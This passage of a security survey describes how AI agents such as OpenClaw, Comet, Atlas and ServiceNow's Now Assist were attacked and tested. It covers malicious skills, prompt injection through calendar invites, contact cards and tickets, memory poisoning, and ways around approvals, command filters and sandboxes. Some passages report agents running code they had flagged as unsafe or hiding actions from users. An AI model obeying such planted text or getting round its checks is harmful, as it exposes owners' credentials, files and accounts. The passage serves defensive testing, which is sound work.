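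The skill's author can then influence everything the agent can reach. Unit 42 notes that nothing isolates a skill from the agent's powers, so a malicious skill can act through any account where the agent is logged in. Many legitimate skills also need broad powers, so a scanner that flagged every powerful skill would flag most of ClawHub, the public registry of OpenClaw skills. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found signs of privileged operations, such as running commands and using credentials, in 85.06% of the ClawHub skills that could be read.

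Suwansathit and colleagues describe a malicious skill that was advertised as providing stock market data but contained no finance functions. Its instructions required the owner to first install a helper program, which was actually malware on an outside site. The agent passed this instruction on to the owner, who was likely to trust it because it came from their own assistant. If the owner ran the program, it ran directly on their computer, bypassing all of OpenClaw's checks on commands.

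### What scans of ClawHub found

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that, at the time of the first large campaign, publishing a skill on ClawHub required only an instruction file and an account older than one week, with no proof of identity. Attackers gave their skills names similar to popular ones and inflated the download counts and ratings.

*ClawHavoc* (2026), by the security company Koi, reports an audit of all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the start of February. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov did the audit with the help of his own OpenClaw agent. They found 341 malicious skills, about 12% of the registry, and Yomtov checked every finding himself. Of these skills, 335 appeared to belong to a single campaign and had nearly identical instructions to install a fake prerequisite.

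On Macs, the fake prerequisite was Atomic macOS Stealer, a program that criminals can rent. It collects saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and keys for logging in to servers. The skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube utilities, automatic updaters and other popular add-ons, and 29 had names resembling ClawHub's own command-line tool.

The six remaining skills worked differently. Two had working prediction-market code with a hidden backdoor that opened when the owner used the skill normally. One was labeled a weather tool but sent the agent's configuration file, which may contain credentials, to an outside address. The other three offered a fake login tool.

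Other teams counted different things, so their totals don't agree:

| Source | Skills examined | Malicious | How they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February 2026 | 2,857, all of ClawHub | 341 | A researcher checked every finding |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | Continued scanning |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | All of ClawHub and the 100 most used skills on skills.sh | 76 | Automated scan, then manual confirmation of some flagged skills |
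| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 in seven registries | 400 | Automated scan, then manual review of all 620 flagged skills |

*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) explains that its 76 is a partial count, because the team didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged. They also counted a copy of a skill separately if it had a new name or author. *MalSkills* (2026) covers far more skills, but its 400 includes only those that its scanner detected.

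The highest count for the February campaign comes from a second group of investigators, cited in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*. They attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, one of which had published 677. Koi found fewer eleven days later in a larger registry, possibly because the investigators had counted copies or deleted skills that its scan did not include.

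Other security companies report similar findings in less detail. Unit 42 notes that Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed in the platform's first few weeks, and that Trend Micro separately confirmed skills that spread Atomic macOS Stealer. Trend Micro also reports, in its own review of OpenClaw, that members of a criminal forum were discussing using skills to run botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

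Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) reports that Snyk, another security company, examined 3,984 skills and found 283 that exposed credentials through careless design. This figure is not a count of malicious skills.

The risk to a typical owner also depends on which skills people install, not just on the share of the registry that is malicious. Xiong and Zhang found that the top 10% of skills received 46.93% of all downloads. One popular malicious skill does more harm than hundreds of copies that nobody installs, though inflated download counts make it hard to know which skills people use.

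### What registry screening catches and misses

After the campaign, ClawHub began working with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. According to *SoK* (2026), the screening compares each file's digital fingerprint with those of known malware, uses a language model to analyse what the skill does, and repeats the scan daily. Fingerprints work well against exact copies of known malicious files. Daily scans can also catch a skill that passed at first, once someone has identified its malware.

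Many malicious skills don't contain the malware themselves. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 of them (86.3%) relied on a fake prerequisite, a program the skill claims to require. If the package contains only a description and a link, there may be no harmful file for a fingerprint to match, so a reviewer or scanner has to read the instructions and check whether the required program is genuine. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) similarly argues that checking the code alone is not enough, because an agent also acts on a skill's documentation.

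*MalSkillBench* also tested scanners on a collection of skills labelled malicious or harmless. Snyk Agent Scan found only 28.7% of the malicious ones, but 93.2% of its alarms were correct. Skill Security Scan found 8.7%, and most of its alarms were false. The collection includes attacks that the researchers generated because real campaigns rarely use them, so a scanner could do better against the skills now in circulation.

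Snyk's 93.2% precision would probably be much lower in a real registry, where nearly all skills are harmless. The published scores imply that the benchmark had about 4,000 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills, and that the scanner wrongly flagged 82 of the harmless ones, or about 2%. If it performed equally well on 150,000 skills of which 400 were malicious, roughly the numbers in *MalSkills*, it would find about 115 of the 400 and wrongly flag about 3,000 harmless skills. Only about one alarm in 28 would be correct. Removing every flagged skill would anger thousands of honest authors, and reviewing them all by hand would require a lot of staff.

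Combining scanners doesn't automatically solve the problem. Xiong and Zhang compared three security scanners on the 61,990 ClawHub skills that all three covered, and the scanners disagreed on 23,702 (38%). Blocking every skill that any scanner flags means accepting the false alarms of all three, but blocking only the skills that all three flag lets an attacker through by evading just one.

Registries that screen skills still miss some malicious ones. *MalSkills* reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three such registries, including ClawHub after its VirusTotal partnership had begun. The researchers confirmed these by hand and reported them, but the registries had not yet confirmed them when the paper was published. It is unknown how many malicious skills both the registries and the researchers' scanner missed.

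Other users provide little scrutiny. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of the skills had neither a star nor a comment. IMDA advises owners to choose skills with public source code and a known publisher, and to avoid any that request more permissions than their stated purpose requires. This would rule out a weather skill that tries to read the agent's configuration file, but an owner has to check the code or the permissions to notice the problem.

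Some security tools are also skills. Koi offers one that checks other skills against its database of malicious ones, so the company has a commercial interest in the problem it describes. Installing such a tool means trusting another stranger's instructions, and by mid-February Koi had found fake security scanners among the malicious skills on ClawHub.

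## Testing instructions hidden in what the agent reads

An agent still reads text written by strangers even if its owner installs no skills and lets nobody else message it. Reviewers test for indirect prompt injection by listing every source of such text, planting a harmless instruction in each and checking whether the agent follows it.

### Listing the sources and planting a marker

Anything the harness copies into the context belongs on the list, including text that few people would think of as a message.

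| Source | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Web pages | The site's owner and anyone who can post a comment there |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address |
| Calendar invitations | Anyone who can invite the owner to a meeting |
| Support tickets | Customers and employees, including those with few permissions |
| Contact cards and location pins | Whoever made the card or pin, even when the owner forwards it |
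| Messages from other agents | Anyone whose text the other agent has read |
| Memory and standing instruction files | Anyone whose text has led the agent to save something |

The planted instruction should have an effect that is harmless and easy to detect. Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* describes a test in which the testers planted text telling OpenClaw to download and run a script from their server. The script only created an empty file. If the file existed afterwards, the agent had run the script, so the testers didn't need to interpret its reply. A reviewer who plants instructions in several sources can use a different file name for each to tell which source's instruction the agent followed.

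If an agent doesn't follow a planted instruction, that means little unless the instruction reached the model. The security company Imperva recorded the traffic between OpenClaw and the model's provider and found that OpenClaw always sent a shared contact's name, but not necessarily the other fields. A tester who put the instruction in the address field might have seen no reaction and wrongly concluded that shared contacts were safe.

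Once the text is in place, the tester asks the agent to do an ordinary task, such as summarising a page or accepting a meeting. The log of tool calls is better evidence than the agent's reply of whether the attack worked, because an agent can carry out the attacker's instruction and still give the user a normal answer.

### Browser agents

Browser agents read text from across the web and act on sites where the user is logged in. Ordinary browsers protect those sites with the same-origin policy, which stops code from one website from reading or changing another. The policy doesn't restrain an agent that moves between tabs as the user would, so instructions hidden in a comment on one site can lead the agent to act on another.

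Zenity, which found the link attack on ChatGPT's agent builder, tested hidden instructions on Comet, a browser made by the search company Perplexity. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes a test with two Google accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim. The attacker's account sent the victim a calendar invitation to a job interview. The testers had put instructions below the usual details, further down than most people would scroll, directing the agent to a website they controlled.

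When the victim asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent went to the website and followed further instructions there. It browsed the folders on the victim's computer, opened a file of dummy credentials and put the contents into a web address on the testers' server. Loading that address sent the credentials to the testers. Comet warned the victim in one version of the attack, but only after sending the data, and gave no warning in another version that ran in the background.

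Zenity Labs calls the technique "intent collision". The agent merges the user's request and the attacker's text into a single plan, in which opening local files looks like a step towards accepting the meeting. Comet could open them because ordinary browsers can. This is safe enough in an ordinary browser, where only the user decides to open local files.

Zenity reported the attack on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity classified it as critical. In January 2026 Perplexity changed the code so that the agent could no longer open local file addresses, regardless of the model's output. Four days later, Zenity Labs found that the agent could still reach the files if the address was written differently. Perplexity fixed this on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed two days later that the attack no longer worked.

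The repair blocks one thing that instructions in an invitation could achieve, but Comet can still follow such instructions, and their other possible effects needed separate repairs. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* describes a second attack, in which Comet operated the victim's password manager and the attacker could steal passwords or take over the account. The password manager was 1Password, according to The Decoder, and both companies released fixes, but some protect only users who switch them on.

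In August 2026, Zenity presented a wider set of attacks at the Black Hat security conference. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* lists five affected products: Comet, ChatGPT Atlas, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. On Comet, Gemini and Edge, the testers could also reach developer tools running on the victim's machine, which might have given them control of the machine. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* reports more than 20 security issues in total. That number depends on how the testers count flaws with a common cause, so the individual attacks are more informative.

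Zenity considered Atlas, OpenAI's browser, the best protected of the products it tested. The attack began with a comment under a popular post on X. When a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the post, the comment led the agent to the testers' website. Atlas then opened WhatsApp Web, where the user was logged in, read the contact list and sent a phishing message to every contact.

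Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes four protections Atlas had against this. One filter judged whether a page looked malicious, another whether its text resembled an injection, and a third whether the user really wanted to act on a sensitive site. The agent also had an instruction to ask the user before sending a message. All four depended on a model's judgement of text, so the testers could keep rewriting their text until it passed. They got past the instruction to ask by making it appear that the user had already agreed.

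A limit written into Atlas's code worked better. In a second attack, Atlas put a tablet in the user's Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the testers', but the limit stopped it from pressing the final purchase button. The testers tried for a couple of days to get around this and failed. They then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order. Rufus placed it but incorrectly told the user that an Xbox was on its way.

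Rufus acted as a confused deputy, carrying out a request from the customer's own account without anyone having injected anything into Rufus itself. The limit in Atlas covered only one button, but the user needed protection against unwanted purchases by any route. A reviewer who finds a blocked action should look for other tools, including other companies' assistants, that can produce the same result.

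Zenity Labs reported both attacks to OpenAI on 11 January 2026. Five weeks later, OpenAI acknowledged the risks and said it was working on resistance to injection. By August, according to Gulf News, OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year and extended them to browsing in its newer ChatGPT app. It had also scheduled Atlas to close on 9 August. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* nevertheless called the findings unpatched. Both descriptions can be accurate, because better filters may make the attacks fail more often without making them impossible, but measuring the effect of the updates would require a retest.

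Zenity attacked Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, with an email containing text invisible to the user. When asked to summarise the latest emails, the agent ran the attacker's code, which copied the inbox and could share every file in the victim's Google Drive. The testers also took over Slack and X accounts by having the agent pass on verification codes that arrived in Gmail. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic classified the findings as "informative", a label that bug-reporting programmes generally use for reports that need no immediate fix.

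Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, told CTech that "this is not a bug we can patch away." OpenAI similarly said in a December 2025 post, quoted by Fortune (2025), that prompt injection in general is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved.'" The claim is convincing for the injection itself but too pessimistic about the damage, since Perplexity stopped its agent from opening local files and Zenity never got Atlas to press the purchase button. Zenity also has a financial stake, as it sells protection for agents and announced $125 million of new funding in the week of the conference.

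### Agents that recruit other agents

The person who plants the text may be a colleague with few permissions. ServiceNow sells software companies use to handle support tickets and internal requests, and its Now Assist feature adds AI agents. Aaron Costello, then head of research at the security company AppOmni, set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents for an administrator to use. One categorizes incident tickets, and the other reads, creates and changes records.

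Costello then created a user who could open tickets but not read other people's. In the description of a new ticket, this user told any agent reading it to copy in the text of a confidential ticket, or to find another agent to do so if it couldn't. When the administrator asked the first agent to categorise the new ticket, the system passed the copying to the second agent. The second agent copied the confidential text into the attacker's ticket, which the attacker could read.

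ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The attack worked because the agents normally run with the permissions of the person who starts the task, in this case an administrator, not those of the person who wrote the text. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address. Costello does not give a success rate, so it is unclear how often the protection fails.

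Three default settings let one agent recruit another. The models available to customers supported this, agents deployed in the same channel were placed on the same team, and each published agent was visible to the others. AppOmni notes that users often don't realise agents have been grouped this way. An administrator could therefore review each agent separately, find the ticket sorter harmless and miss what it could do through another agent on its team.

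ServiceNow replied that the system was working as designed. It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk but left the feature on by default, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. Costello himself told The Hacker News (2025) that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" but follows from the default settings. ServiceNow has a point, since every component worked as intended and customers pay for specialised agents that cooperate. Even so, a user read a ticket that the company's access rules were meant to keep from that user.

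Costello also told AdExchanger that the only fix was to have a person approve the agents' actions, which would undo much of the automation. His own article offers a partial alternative, which is for companies to put agents into separate teams so that one that reads strangers' tickets can't call on one that changes records. A hijacked agent would still follow the ticket's instructions, but with far fewer tools. He would also prefer ServiceNow to leave the feature off until a customer turns it on. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for these agents, though neither measure requires it.

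### Contact cards and location pins

Imperva's tests of OpenClaw, which used a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, covered sources that most reviewers would overlook. The testers began with a picture containing an instruction in nearly invisible lettering. The agent ignored it, and Imperva thinks this is probably because researchers have reported the trick many times and developers have trained models against it. The testers then tried objects that would rarely have appeared in a model's training data.

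They put the same instruction in the name of a WhatsApp contact, in the name field of a vCard (a standard file for exchanging contact details) and in the label of a shared location. All three worked, but the victim first had to forward the item to the agent, perhaps to look up a new business contact. The phone displayed only the beginning of the long name, so the victim had no reason to suspect there was more.

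The cause was in the harness. OpenClaw put markers around text from web pages to label it as untrusted, but it inserted contact names and location labels into the owner's message without markers. The characters it used to show where a contact ended could also appear in a name, so the model had no way to separate the name from the owner's words. This resembles SQL injection more closely than most prompt injection does, because ordinary code mixed data with instructions before the model received them.

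OpenClaw version 2026.4.23 moves contact names, vCard fields and location labels into a separate section for untrusted data. Its developers made this change even though they normally close reports that show only prompt injection. Imperva saw similar behaviour in other personal assistants but doesn't name them.

The change helps only as far as the model follows the label. In *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026) had already tested the markers that OpenClaw puts around web pages. They found that OpenClaw removed exact copies of its markers from outside text but let imitations through. When the text contained an imitation, the model ignored the user's request and ran the testers' code. A harness can filter out known imitations but can't list every text that a model might mistake for a marker.

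Some successful attack emails contain no disguised instructions. The Hacker News describes tests by Varonis, another security company, of an OpenClaw agent that had a mailbox of invented business data and instructions to verify senders before acting. The testers used Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. An email from an outside address, supposedly from a team leader dealing with an emergency, asked for access to a system, and the agent sent back mock keys and passwords. A routine-sounding request for a customer list also succeeded. The agent was better at recognising technical tricks, and it stopped before granting access to a malicious app that posed as a timesheet tool.

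### Instructions that outlive their source

A hijacked task normally ends with the conversation. But if the planted text gets the agent to save something, the saved content can affect later conversations, even if the agent never reopens the original email or page.

McCauley and colleagues, who work for the security company HiddenLayer, demonstrated this on OpenClaw in February 2026:

1. A user asked the agent to summarise a web page, and the text of the page led it to download and run an installation script. OpenClaw neither asked for approval nor ran the script in a sandbox.
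2. The script added instructions to a file of recurring tasks. OpenClaw carries out the tasks in this file every 30 minutes and also loads the file into the context at the start of each new chat.
3. The added instructions directed the agent to visit the testers' server regularly and carry out whatever tasks it found there.

After the second step, the attacker no longer needed the web page. Even if the owner closed it and started a new chat, the agent would still collect the attacker's instructions. Deleting the page or blocking its address would not have helped. The owner would have had to find and clean the file, and by then the agent might have changed other files.

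In a smaller test, a planted instruction altered the agent's memory, making the agent write only in capital letters in every later chat. Capital letters are a convenient marker for a reviewer because they are harmless and obvious. Memory can outlast a chat, so a reviewer who tests only within one conversation will miss such failures. After planting the text, the reviewer has to delete the original, start a new session and make a request related to the saved text.

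McCauley and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that OpenClaw builds its standing instructions from files the agent can edit. They contrast this with a rule from operating-system security known as "write xor execute", under which a program can't modify the instructions it is running. For an agent, this would mean storing the standing instructions, skills and tool settings where it can read but not change them, and having the owner approve each update. The rule is harder to apply to memory, because the agent has to write to its memory to remember anything new.

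Two studies from 2026 measured how often a single email can plant a false memory. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, used a real mail server and inboxes that mixed harmless emails with one from an attacker. An attack counted as successful only if it met three conditions:

- The agent saved the false memory.
- Its reply to the user gave no sign of this.
- The memory changed the agent's behaviour in a later session.

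The attacker could send only one email and received no feedback. To write it, Zhang and colleagues trained a language model on a copy of a typical agent, rewarding the model when an email got the copy to save the memory without mentioning it. They then tested the emails on 56 cases not used in training. The attack succeeded in 49 (87.5%) on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 40 (71.4%) on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two agents differ in both harness and model, so the figures don't show which made the second agent more resistant.

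These rates apply when the user sees neither the agent's tool calls nor its memory files, which is realistic for someone who talks to an assistant through a chat app. The agent may also read the email during a scheduled inbox check, when nobody is watching. An owner who regularly read the memory file might notice the false entry, though Zhang and colleagues note that the file keeps growing and that some agents store their memory in databases not meant for people to read.

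*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested five agents with four models, measuring separately how often the agents stored an attacker's content and how often that content influenced a later task. On average, the rates were about 98% and 60%. In one example, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

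The 60% figure is a better guide to the harm than the 98%, because agents with long-term memory tend to record every interaction, so an attacker hardly needs to trick them into saving one more. The address example also shows why filters have difficulty, since the email can be just a plausible statement with no command for a filter to recognise. A careful assistant would confirm the change with the colleague, but would have to use the old address to do so.

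Torres and colleagues propose two controls: a policy on what the agent may save, and a screen that checks each stored entry before the agent uses it. They report that these controls sharply reduced successful attacks and made the agent only slightly less useful. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that their emails still worked against several existing defences, including filters on incoming text. Each team tested its own attack, so it is unclear whether the proposed controls would stop emails that an attacker had trained to get past them.

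### How often hidden instructions succeed

The security companies' demonstrations mostly describe attacks that worked and give no success rates. A public competition run by Gray Swan AI gives a better idea of how often attacks fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes.

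The competition had 41 scenarios, in which an agent used tools, worked on code or operated a computer through its screen. Participants wrote text for one marked place in an email, file, web page or similar source. To succeed, the text usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final answer. In one scenario, an agent sorting emails had to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked the tool calls, and a language model judged the answer.

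Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers, which suggests that the models share weaknesses.

Several features of the competition affect these rates. Participants knew the conversation leading up to their text and which tool call they had to produce, while real attackers often know neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the results as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn. However, an attack that harmed the user usually counted as a failure if the agent's answer revealed it. Most of the models also ran without their extended reasoning, to keep the comparison fair to models that lack it.

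The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could try a text, see how the agent responded and then decide whether to submit it for judging. About 12.8% of the 67,634 submitted attempts succeeded. The 3.2% rate includes many drafts that participants chose not to submit.

These percentages can't be compared with the 87.5% from the memory study. In the competition, hundreds of people of varying skill tried to trigger a specified harmful action immediately, using whatever approach occurred to them, and the percentages include every draft. In the memory study, a trained system wrote one polished email per case to plant a false memory that would affect a later session. The models were also different.

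In the test of Claude Code that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three models newer than those in the competition. If each attempt had an independent 0.4% chance of success, 720 failures in a row would still occur about one time in 18, so the test can't rule out a rate slightly below the 0.5% of Claude Opus 4.5. Both the test and the competition came before the models released in September 2026, so their rates don't carry over to those models.

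Attackers can repeat their attempts, so even a low success rate of 0.5% per attempt adds up quickly, as the earlier calculation showed. In the competition, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked. One comment on a popular post can also reach many agents at once. If 10,000 agents read it and each had a 0.5% chance of obeying, about 50 would obey.

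The average matters even less when attackers can practise. Anyone can open an account with the same browser or assistant and send it hostile text until something works, and the victim never sees the failed attempts. Zenity Labs developed the attack on Comet this way, testing and revising the calendar invitation on its own test account until it worked reliably with a wide range of ordinary requests. A real attacker would then have needed to send the victim only one invitation.

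## Testing approvals, command filters and sandboxes

The model will follow some hidden instructions, so reviewers also test whether an approval step, a command filter (code that decides which commands the agent may run) or a sandbox can stop the harmful actions that result. Each barrier needs its own test, because if the filter blocks every attack in a review, reviewers may not discover that the sandbox would have blocked none.

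All three barriers failed in IBM Research's 2025 penetration test of the GitHub bug-fixing assistant. A developer could approve a stranger's malicious bug report, and the resulting commands could pass the assistant's command filter and escape the container where they ran.

### Approving text that nobody can see

The assistant worked in two phases. When a developer tagged an issue, one or more agents looked for the cause of the bug and suggested a repair. The assistant chose among their answers by majority vote or with a model, then posted the result as a comment. If the developer had asked for editing, more agents wrote the code changes, and a model picked the best version for the developer to review. The developer therefore had two chances to stop an attack, before the agents started and after they finished.

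Eykholt and colleagues asked the assistant's developers what protections they had put in place. One answer was that a user who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent." This assumes that the user can see what the agent will receive. GitHub issues use Markdown, a notation for headings, links and other formatting. GitHub shows the user the formatted page, but the assistant received the raw text. The testers put instructions in Markdown that appears on the page as blank space, so even a developer who read the whole page would have approved instructions they could not see.

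A tag is also weak evidence of what the developer has agreed to. Someone who tags a bug report wants the bug analysed, and probably doesn't expect the assistant to run an unknown program on a server. To give meaningful consent, the developer would have to see each command before it ran, which would make the assistant much less convenient.

The final review had a different weakness. The assistant checked the error messages in an issue against the project's code, and when the two disagreed, it often treated the issue as correct. An attacker could invent an error and tell the assistant to change its own copy of the code until the error seemed real. The original project was unchanged, but the assistant then proposed a repair based on the altered copy. A developer reviewing the repair would see a plausible fix for the reported bug. Eykholt and colleagues did not measure how many developers would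 have accepted it.

To test an approval step, a reviewer can compare the text on the approver's screen with the text in the model's context, and compare the approved action with the tool calls in the log. The reviewer can also check when the approval request appears, which actions trigger it and whether it is switched on.

An approval can come too late to prevent an attack. The security company Check Point found flaws in Claude Code that an attacker could exploit through configuration files in a hostile project. SecHub's *Check Point Researchers Expose Critical Claude Code Flaws* reports that once a programmer copied and opened the project, the files could run hidden commands and redirect traffic carrying the programmer's access key before the programmer had consented. TechRadar's *Security experts flag multiple issues in Claude Code* reports that Anthropic patched the flaws before Check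 Point published them.

An approval rule can also cover only one route to an action. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, can write workflows, which are scripts that GitHub runs automatically and that may have access to a project's passwords and tokens. GitHub required approval for every workflow run that Copilot triggered, but Khan's *Copilot or Coconspirator* points out that other people could still trigger workflows Copilot had written. The rule did not cover those runs, even though the danger came from Copilot having written the script.

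Sometimes another program switches off the approval step. In April 2026 a user of Paperclip, software for managing agents, reported that a Codex agent had sent a real email from the user's Gmail account. The user had connected Gmail to ChatGPT but never to Paperclip, according to the report in GitLab's *GHSA-gqqj-85qm-8qhf* (2026). A fuller excerpt of the report in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-35313* adds that Paperclip bypassed Codex's approvals and sandbox by default. This is one user's account, but the default is easy to check. A reviewer who tested Codex alone would not have found it.

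Coding agents increasingly offer modes in which software decides whether to approve actions. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes instructions spread through a software library that led Claude Code in its automatic mode (with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and Codex in its automatic review mode (with GPT-5.5) to run an attacker's code. Yet Sonnet 5 is also one of the three models that withstood all 720 attempts in the test Anthropic commissioned. Different versions of Claude Code may partly explain the different results. The contrast also shows that a clean result is little evidence of resistance to attacks the testers did not try.

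### Permitted commands with unexpected powers

Besides relying on approval, the GitHub assistant's developers had it run commands through a tool that accepted only those on an allowlist. They compiled the list from commands the assistant often used in benchmark tests of its ability, leaving out those they considered dangerous, such as the one for deleting files. The tool also rejected certain command options and any attempt to redirect a command's output.

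Two ordinary programs on the allowlist, one for editing text and one for finding files, have lesser-known features that can start other programs. The developers had banned one of these features but missed a similar one. Eykholt and colleagues also found that once a command matched the allowlist, the tool skipped its check for forbidden commands, so an attacker could attach a forbidden command to a permitted one.

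As a result, anyone who could open an issue could get the assistant to run arbitrary code on its host servers if a developer tagged the issue. Repository owners could do this more easily by storing a hostile script in their own project and having the assistant run it, because the assistant copied the whole project to its servers.

The filter failed because it compared a command's text with patterns, but the command's effect depends on how the program interprets that text. The developers made this worse by compiling the list from benchmark tests, which show what commands an agent needs but not what else those commands can do.

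To test such a filter, reviewers have to read the documentation of every permitted program and look for features that start programs, open files elsewhere or contact other computers. They can then try each feature with a harmless effect, such as creating an empty file. It helps to send some of these tool calls straight to the harness, because the filter goes untested if the model refuses to produce a dangerous call, and a different model or a reworded request might later produce it.

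### What a container can still reach

Once the filter had failed, the possible damage depended on what the container could reach. The testers got the assistant to open a connection from its container to an outside server, which let them run commands in the container directly. From there, they could reach internal resources, including cloud storage with copies of customers' registered repositories. A hostile issue in one project could therefore have exposed private code from another. The testers worked in a separate pre-production environment, so they did not disrupt the live service.

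The developers had assumed their cloud infrastructure was secure enough because it had already hosted other applications, but those applications offered a fixed set of functions. An agent can write and run new commands in response to text from strangers, so an attacker who controls the agent is in a similar position to a malicious employee with access to the servers. The monitoring did not flag the attack because the commands came from a trusted internal service. The platform also did not always log the agent's reasoning and actions, which would have made it harder to work out why the agent had misbehaved.

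IBM's other test was of the agent builder, which let customers publish chatbots at a public web address. The builder's Python tool ran programs that the model wrote, and another tool let customers create new tools by supplying their own code. The developers had imposed few restrictions because they regarded the product as a playground and expected customers to add safeguards before putting an agent into production.

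That expectation doesn't fit the way the product worked, because the code ran on the provider's servers and customers can't restrict the provider's network. The attacker in this test was also a customer and would have no reason to add safeguards.

When the testers asked an agent for a program that would connect the container to an outside server, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The tool for creating new tools had a debugging page where customers could run their own code with any input. The model wasn't involved, so even one that refused every dangerous request couldn't have prevented this.

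Eykholt and colleagues found several weaknesses in the builder's containers:

- Code could connect to any outside address.
- The containers blocked few system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, and they kept access to sensitive resources on the host computer.
- The containers held security certificates, the addresses of internal services and other details that could help an attacker move further into the provider's systems.
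- Files remained in storage after a session had ended, so one user might find data left by another.

The testers reported the flaws to the developers of both products. The paper doesn't say which repairs followed or whether anyone tested them. The results show that putting code in a container gives little protection by itself, but a sample of two products from one year is too small to show how common such weak containers are.

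A reviewer can check a sandbox from the inside by trying to contact a server they control and by searching for readable credentials and internal services that accept connections. To check whether storage is temporary, the reviewer leaves a harmless marker file and looks for it in a new session, then again from a second account. The second account is easy to forget because a reviewer normally works with only one.

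### Two ChatGPT accounts and a shared service

ChatGPT also runs code in containers, which are much more restricted than the containers IBM tested. ChatGPT's containers have no direct internet access, and those belonging to different accounts can't contact each other. In September 2026, Check Point published a way around this separation.

Programs often need extra software packages, so OpenAI let the containers fetch them from an internal service instead of opening the containers to the internet. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that the service let users attach text or other data to each package as a label. Check Point's researchers wrote a label from one account's container and could read it from another account's container moments later. They split longer data into pieces and reassembled it in the second container.

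To get anything from a victim's account, an attacker needs an instruction in the victim's session as well as a shared label. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways the instruction could get there: the victim pastes in a hostile prompt, opens a shared conversation that contains one, or uses a custom version of ChatGPT with the instruction in its settings. After the victim then sent one ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it and, in the same turn, fetched the attacker's order from a label, carried it out and left the result in the same service for the attacker to collect.

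In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT read email from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's account. The attacker needed neither a password nor a server of their own. The attacker could obtain only what the victim's session could already access, so a user with no connected apps risked exposing only the contents of the chat.

The channel no longer existed when Check Point finished its report, and OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the package service involved. For users who want more protection, eSecurity Planet recommends ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app performs an action. Neither eSecurity Planet nor TechRadar reports a test of the attack with this setting on.

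Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes another leak, found earlier in the year, in which messages and uploaded files could leave ChatGPT's supposedly isolated containers through a hidden path to the public internet. The Hacker News (2026) reports that ChatGPT neither warned users that data was being sent out nor asked them to confirm it, and that OpenAI closed the path on 20 February.

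Both leaks used services that the containers had some reason to reach, so checking for an open internet connection alone would have missed them. A reviewer has to list everything a container can contact, however harmless it seems, and check whether the container can write anything there that an outsider can read. Few people would think of a package service's labels as a way to send messages, because the service is meant to deliver software.

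### Default pipelines from three vendors

IBM's testers found barriers with obvious holes. Elad Meged of Novee Security, a company that builds AI agents for penetration testing, attacked three products whose makers had put far more work into their barriers: Anthropic's Claude Code Action, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI. All three can run in a pipeline, a series of automatic jobs that starts when something happens in a repository, such as a stranger opening an issue.

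A pipeline usually has nobody present to approve each command, so the harness has to make every decision. The pipeline also holds secrets, such as the tokens it uses to change the project's code. Meged attacked the vendors' own repositories in their default configurations. Witts (2026) notes in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the vendors therefore could not blame a customer's settings.

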